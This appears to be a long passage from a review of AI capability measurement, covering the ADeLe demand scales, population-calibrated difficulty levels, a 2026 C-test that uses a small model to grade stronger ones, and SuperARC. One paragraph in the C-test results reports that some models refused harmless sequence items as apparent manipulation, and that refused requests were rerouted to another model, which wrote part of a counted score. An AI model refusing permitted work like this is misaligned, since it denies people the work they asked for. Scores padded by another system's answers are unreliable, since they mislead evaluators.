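| Items from unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels are no better than the fine-tuned Llama at telling successes from failures. But once GPT-4o has annotated the items, training on the demand levels takes 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand levels also give more accurate predictions on unseen benchmarks, where the predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

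The figures for o1 are less encouraging for measuring minds beyond human level. It was the most capable of the 15 models, and the score for predicting its successes fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think the battery has too few hard items for the strongest models, which is plausible, since o1 got 84% of the items right. But this shortage means the evidence for the method is strongest for models well within the test's range.

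### Calibrating the levels to humanity

Level 4 in logic is comparable with level 4 in law only if the levels have a common meaning. Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(L−1) can solve an item at level L. The Sally-Anne example doesn't fit this rule, because most five-year-olds pass it, whereas only about one person in 1,000 should pass an item at level 4.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace the rule of thumb with data. Hernández-Orallo is again a co-author. They define an item's level by the share p of the world population that would get it right:

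L = −log_B(p), or equivalently p = B^(−L)

If the base B is 10, an item at level 3 is one that a person in 1,000 can solve. (The earlier rule would make it one in 100.)

They use text-only questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for children of about 9 to 10 and 13 to 14
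- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, with data from well over 200,000 people, many of them students
- UK Biobank, a health study in which 168,415 adults had two minutes to answer up to 13 reasoning questions
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions for which 189 people in the US and UK supplied answers

None of these samples resembles humanity as a whole, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate what percentage of the world's people would answer each question correctly, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age and health. The prompt contains the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. In one example from PISA, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19% succeeded. The researchers used five language models and 27 wordings of the prompt.

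Nobody knows the true success rate for all of humanity, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as one country or the younger participants, and asked for the rate of the whole sample. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 6.8 points for reusing the subgroup's rate. On PISA, the error was 9 to 11 points.

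On TIMSS, the estimates were mostly no improvement on reusing the subgroup's rate, with errors of 12 to 16 points against 13. They also correlated less well with the true rates, at 0.53 to 0.71 against 0.83. When Romero and colleagues grouped the countries, the correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows. They may be right, but most people live outside the countries where it works, and extrapolating from a sample to the whole world is a larger step than the one they tested.

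They used the estimated percentages to check whether each extra level makes success ten times rarer. For each ability, they took the items on which it was the highest demand, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the base.

| Ability | Estimated base B | Level at which one person in 8 billion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 6.6 |
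| Attention and scanning | 17.19 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 14.0 |
| Conceptualisation and learning | 3.17 | 19.8 |
| Atypicality | 2.99 | 20.8 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 41.2 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 48.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 98.7 |

The last column is calculated from the definition of a level, taking each base at face value. The bases differ so much that success at the same level is clearly not equally rare on every scale. From level 1 to level 5, success becomes about nine times rarer in quantitative reasoning and a million times rarer in volume. With a base of 10, it would become 10,000 times rarer in both. For modelling minds, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, making higher levels easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of items at levels 3 and 4.

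They conclude that the rubrics need adjusting and that the top levels for comprehension and spatial reasoning are too easy. The human data may partly explain the low bases. Tests for schoolchildren and the general public contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 can solve, so they offer little evidence about the upper levels.

### Do the scales go beyond people?

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as running from zero to infinity, but the top level in the first set of rubrics is "5+". By the original rule of thumb, about one person in 10,000 reaches the start of that level, so the present items are well within the human range.

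A score above 5 comes from extending the fitted curve past the hardest items. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of items at level 3 and 70% at level 5. A logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at level 6.3. If the success rate at level 5 were 75%, the curve would cross 50% at 7.0. The curve for volume has only 48 items at level 5, so chance could easily shift the success rate there by 5 percentage points. The actual fitting procedure also adds an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gives it half of the total weight, so scores above 5 depend partly on that assumption.

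To measure stronger models, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, for levels 5 to "10+", that annotators would apply only to items already at 5+. With a base of 10 and about 8 billion people, an item that exactly one living person can solve has a level of 9.9. Above that, the share of humanity that succeeds is zero for every item, so it can't distinguish level 11 from level 15. This is the old problem of an item that everyone in the sample fails, with all of humanity as the sample, and intrinsic difficulty avoids it.

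A rubric could instead describe level 12 in words rather than by population shares, but then someone has to recognise an item that fits the description. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's secondary authors, points out that an annotator only has to judge how hard an item is, which is often easier than solving it. For example, one can judge how hard it is to make a working web page without making it. But people can judge this because they have built many web pages. If nobody has solved a problem, an annotator can't be sure that it has no short, easy solution.

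Human checkers had trouble even with existing items. Zhou and colleagues attribute some disagreement between annotators to questions beyond the annotators' expertise. They also used GPT-4o to look for items whose official answer might be wrong, and a researcher with a background in computer science reviewed 50 of the items it rated worst. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was uncertain about the other 62%.

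Volume is easier to extend than the other scales because it is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to finish a task. A task that would take a person a thousand years has a definite place on the scale, if someone can estimate the time. But the scale leaves out tasks that people could never finish.

### Reception and the choice of abilities

Much of the published comment on ADeLe comes from people who worked on it. In a post, the secondary author calls the improvement in telling successes from failures modest, and gives more weight to the better-calibrated probabilities and to scales that people can interpret. The same author concedes that the 18 abilities are fairly correlated within the models tested. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted about as well as all 18, but kept the full set because it explains more.

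The ADeLe Team prefers its method to several rivals. The research group METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they complete would take people. This measure resembles the volume scale but has only one dimension. The OECD has published scales for several abilities, and experts use them to assign levels to AI systems. The team would rather derive levels from test results, but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and useful to policymakers.

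One objection is that people chose these abilities by studying people, other animals and the AI of the time. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because its makers want people to understand it. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice matters little, as long as researchers check how well the list predicts success and keep the dimensions that help. This is a reasonable defence of ADeLe as a tool for prediction, but it also means that good predictions don't show that a mind is made up of these 18 abilities.

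The most important assumption for superhuman systems, stated in the secondary author's post, is that "there will not be very alien capabilities" that only they exhibit. The team could discover such a capability if a system kept succeeding on items where its profile predicted failure. But the test would have to include items that require the capability, and the people who write the items may not know it exists.

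## The 2026 C-test, in which a weaker model examines stronger ones

ADeLe's scales stop where people can no longer judge how hard an item is. In *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026), Hernández-Orallo returns to computing difficulty from the item itself. He presents a new C-test in which a small language model sets the difficulty of items for much stronger models. It is his most direct answer so far to whether a tester can grade a mind more able than their own.

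The test relies on the fact that running a rule is often much easier than working it out from its results. One of the sequences begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours are snooker balls in order of value, and the numbers come from a fixed series of steps that anyone can do with a pencil. Brown is worth 4. Multiplying 4 by itself gives 16, squaring that gives 256, adding the digits gives 13, adding the original 4 gives 17, and reversing the digits gives 71. The last step halves the result if it is even, so 71 stays the same.

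Twelve language models were given 60 terms of this sequence and three attempts each to continue it correctly. All of them failed, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the Google model that had written the rule.

### A language model as the reference machine

The original C-test measured program length on a tiny universal machine that had no built-in information about the world. A program for that machine has to spell out all 74 letters in the names of the months. A language model already contains this information, so a program for it can be a phrase in ordinary English. The model runs the program by reasoning in writing and then giving an answer.

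Hernández-Orallo measures the length of a phrase by how improbable the model finds it. A language model gives a probability P to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10 bits. The cost of a phrase p, given the visible terms x, is the sum over its tokens:

c(p | x) = −Σ log₂ P(pᵢ | x, p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁)

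The difficulty of an item is then a version of Levin's Kt:

Kt = min { c(p | x) + log₂ τ(p, x) }

The minimum is over all phrases p that lead the model to the right continuation, and τ is the number of tokens the model uses. In effect, p is a hint, and the difficulty is how much of a hint the reference model needs. If it needs none, the difficulty depends only on the running time. A model that generated hints at random, according to its own probabilities, would produce a particular 30-bit hint about once in a billion tries.

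### One item from start to finish

Gemini 3.6 Flash writes each item from a theme, a number of familiar lists to recall and a number of operations to perform. Recalling the lists corresponds roughly to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, and performing the operations to fluid intelligence.

One item's theme was Michelin star tiers, with three lists and no operations. Gemini's rule cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, so the sequence begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday".

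To validate the item, Gemini then runs the rule several times in fresh sessions, without seeing the original sequence. The item is valid if the results agree, and here they matched on all 70 terms.

The item must also be unquestionable, meaning that no rule of similar complexity continues the series differently. Gemini writes other wordings of the rule and rival rules that fit the first few terms but then depart from the sequence. The reference machine, Qwen3-14B, is a 14-billion-parameter model that runs on one modest graphics processor. It assigned the simplest wording a complexity of 131.5 bits. A rival disqualifies the item if its complexity is at most 20.6 bits higher, which is the amount that the simplest possible exception adds to a rule.

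After five terms, a rule that repeats those five forever has a complexity of 138.9 bits, so five terms are too few. After 13, the simplest competing rule has a complexity of 165.0 bits, and the item passes. These complexities are calculated without taking the visible terms as given. Otherwise, "repeat what you see" would have almost no complexity and would disqualify every item.

For certification, Qwen3-14B is given the 13 terms and has to write the next 20. Without a hint, it goes from "bitter" back to "sweet" because the terms include only four tastes. The hint "basic tastes" doesn't help. With the hint "5 basic tastes", which takes 31.6 bits, the model continues the sequence correctly, using 1,184 tokens. The item's difficulty is 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 41.8 bits.

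Finally, the examinees see the same 13 terms and write the next five, and an attempt counts only if all five are right. The fifth taste is umami. Fourteen of the 36 attempts succeeded, and the most common mistake was going back to "sweet", as Qwen3-14B had done.

It isn't clear that this answer is wrong. A rule with four basic tastes fits all 13 terms. Gemini wrote a rival of this kind, but its wording took too many bits to disqualify the item. Inserting the word "four" into the lowest-bit wording of the official rule would probably add far fewer than 20.6 bits, and the item would then fail. Hernández-Orallo found that using fewer rivals would hardly have changed which items passed, but this doesn't show that Gemini worded its rivals in as few bits as possible.

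### Results for twelve models

Gemini wrote 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Qwen3-14B found 71 of these unquestionable and certified 51, with difficulties from 8 to 380 bits. The examinees ranged from two small open models to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They did not include the newer GPT-6 models, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The six strongest models answered correctly in 98% of attempts on items below 50 bits, 65% between 100 and 150 bits, and 19% above 190 bits.

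A model's ability is again the difficulty at which its fitted characteristic curve crosses 50%. This is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 143 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of the models tested also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which derives difficulty from models' results, and the two rankings correlate at +0.76. That is good agreement for scales built so differently, although ten models is a small sample.

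Hernández-Orallo calls the range of difficulty beyond a model's reach its supra-intelligence window. The window runs from the difficulty at which the model's fitted success rate falls below one third to that of the hardest certified item. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs from 190 to 380 bits.

The scores of the Anthropic models are less reliable than the others. These models refused many items, perhaps because their safety filters flagged odd strings of text as attempts at manipulation. He therefore used a setting that passes refused requests to another model, which seems to have written about two fifths of the replies counted in Fable 5.1's score.

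### The ten items in the window

Only ten certified items are above 190 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 27% of its attempts on them, and it solved two of the ten more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for two out of ten is 3% to 56%, so its true success rate in the window could be well above one third.

Two of the ten items, rated at 237 and 242 bits, are probably easier than their ratings. Each rating is only an upper bound, because the search may have missed a hint with fewer bits. Both items use familiar lists, such as the days of the week and the colours of the rainbow, which the hints for Qwen3-14B spelled out in full. The six strongest models solved them in 78% and 61% of attempts.

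Another item, at 201 bits, lists chemical element symbols whose atomic numbers come from two interleaved doubling sequences. By the end of the 60 visible terms, each block of eight symbols appears twice in a row, so a model can produce the next five terms by copying earlier ones, without finding the rule.

The hardest item, at 380 bits, has a more serious problem. It cycles through four lists of four words, mostly from *A Christmas Carol*, and writes each word backwards with its position in the sequence. One of the lists is "silent, jingle, deck, joy". The examinees see 13 terms and must supply the next three words, "future", "cratchit" and "joy", none of which has appeared. A model could work out the whole pattern and still have to guess that the carol after "deck" is "joy" and not "hark". A rule with a different word there would be about as complex, so the item should have failed the check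 for unquestionability. Without it, the window ends at 303 bits.

The remaining six items, between 192 and 303 bits, are better evidence. The twelve models got 4 of 216 attempts right on them, yet Qwen3-14B could run all six rules once it had a description. Qwen3-14B is clearly weaker than the best examinees. It solved 21 of 28 mostly easy items, while six examinees were right more than 90% of the time on the same items.

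Gemini 3.6 Flash, which composes and verifies the items, has an ability of 140 bits, only about 20 below GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing the test doesn't seem to have helped it much as an examinee. It scored 12 bits higher than its place on the Epoch index predicts, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no part in making the items, scored 11 and 9 bits above their predicted scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right in only 54% of its attempts on the 71 unquestionable items, all of which it had written.

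### How the tester knows the answer

The answer key depends only on running the rule correctly, so no one has to solve the item to produce it. Gemini has to produce the same terms in repeated runs, and Qwen3-14B then has to produce up to 20 of them from its hint. These checks catch random slips but can miss a mistake that both models make.

Hernández-Orallo checked the items after the examination. He found that in one, which only another reference machine had certified, Gemini had repeated an arithmetic slip in 15 terms. In three of the 51, the visible terms have a simpler reading than the official one. One of these numbers the words "mary had a little lamb", and the answer key then starts again from "mary", while the examinees reasonably continued the nursery rhyme. Without the faulty items, the correlation between difficulty and success strengthens to −0.84.

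He kept them in the results and suggests recomputing formal rules with an ordinary program. That would work for most of the hardest items, which are largely arithmetic, but it would not have caught the Christmas item, because the fault there is the choice of visible terms.

### Does the measure matter, and does the machine?

Much simpler measures predict success almost as well as Kt. Kt without its time term has a correlation of −0.78 with success. The cost of the visible terms alone and the number of characters in Gemini's original rule each have a correlation of −0.68. A statistical comparison over the 51 items doesn't clearly show that Kt predicts success better than the cost of the visible terms.

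The results therefore support the idea that rules are harder to find when they take more information to state, but they provide little evidence about Levin's formula in particular. On the harder half of the items, the success of the six strongest models correlates more strongly with Kt (−0.48) than with the length of the rule (−0.31). Hernández-Orallo expects running time to matter more in tasks that need longer reasoning. But Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, so even a million tokens would add only about 20 bits.

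The choice of reference machine makes a larger difference. He repeated the unquestionability and certification stages with two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and the smaller Qwen3-8B.

| Reference machine | Certified items | Hardest item (bits) | Correlation with success | Window for GPT-5.6 Sol (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 | −0.79 | 190–380 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 187 | −0.72 | 178–187 |
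| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 | −0.53 | none |

With Qwen3-8B, the fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third only at 283 bits, far above the hardest item. The ratings of individual items also vary a lot between machines. One sequence, "yra1, yra2, hcr3", is made by reversing the names of the months, keeping the first three letters and adding a number. Qwen3-14B can continue it from the hint "Month names reversed", so the sequence's difficulty on that machine is 50 bits. The other two machines need the whole rule, which gives ratings of 114 and 128 bits.

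An old objection is that complexity depends on the reference machine. The ranking of the examinees barely changes between machines, though, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Abilities measured with different machines are also roughly proportional, like temperatures on two scales that share a zero.

The table also shows a limit to how weak the examiner can be. It has to carry out the rule without error, even though it doesn't have to find it, and Qwen3-8B could not do this for the hardest items. All ten items above 190 bits depend on Qwen3-14B alone. Examining much more capable minds would probably require longer rules and a machine that can run them reliably.

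A machine that could execute code would go further, but it would admit a new kind of bad item. Cryptographers design some functions to be easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. A rule based on one could have a short description and a low Kt, even if no mind could recover it. Qwen3-14B can't compute such functions by reasoning in words, so these items fail certification for now.

No people took the test, so nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. The window is "supra-intelligence" only relative to these twelve models. All the items are sequences, and most draw on English and Western culture.

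### SuperARC and the ARC puzzles

Another recent test also draws on algorithmic information theory. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), asked language models for formulas that reproduce 100 short binary sequences. Their score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gives a correct formula that isn't just a copy, ρ₂ is the share for which it only lists the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ is the share for which it prints the sequence. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and rewards compression.

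The highest-scoring language model, ChatGPT-4.5, listed positions every time and scored 0.042. Several newer ones, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got every answer wrong and scored 0. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* presents the results as a sign that leading models are still far from general intelligence or superintelligence.

Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences and doesn't check for rival continuations. He also finds it unsurprising that models mostly print the sequence, which seems fair because for most short binary strings, no program is much shorter than one that prints the string.

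The two sides also disagree about whether a test should measure recalled knowledge. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues left integer sequences out of the main score because the models did better on them, which the researchers attribute to memorised formulas. The items in the new C-test partly measure recall of shared knowledge.

The zeros are hard to accept as measures of ability. ChatGPT-4o mini reproduced every sequence by printing it, and ChatGPT-5.2 could surely have done the same. It may have tried to find a real formula and failed, in which case copying a sequence scored higher than trying to explain it. By design, the perfect score of 1 goes to a method for estimating complexity that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also used to build the test, so a mind that does better than their method cannot score higher.

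Hernández-Orallo also criticizes the ARC puzzles. François Chollet started from algorithmic information theory, but the puzzles are made without it. People design most of them by hand, and human performance sets their difficulty, so the scale ends at about the human level. Several versions have saturated, and each time the designers have had to start again. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a search for simple rival solutions might expose weaknesses in the puzzles, but he hasn't carried one out.
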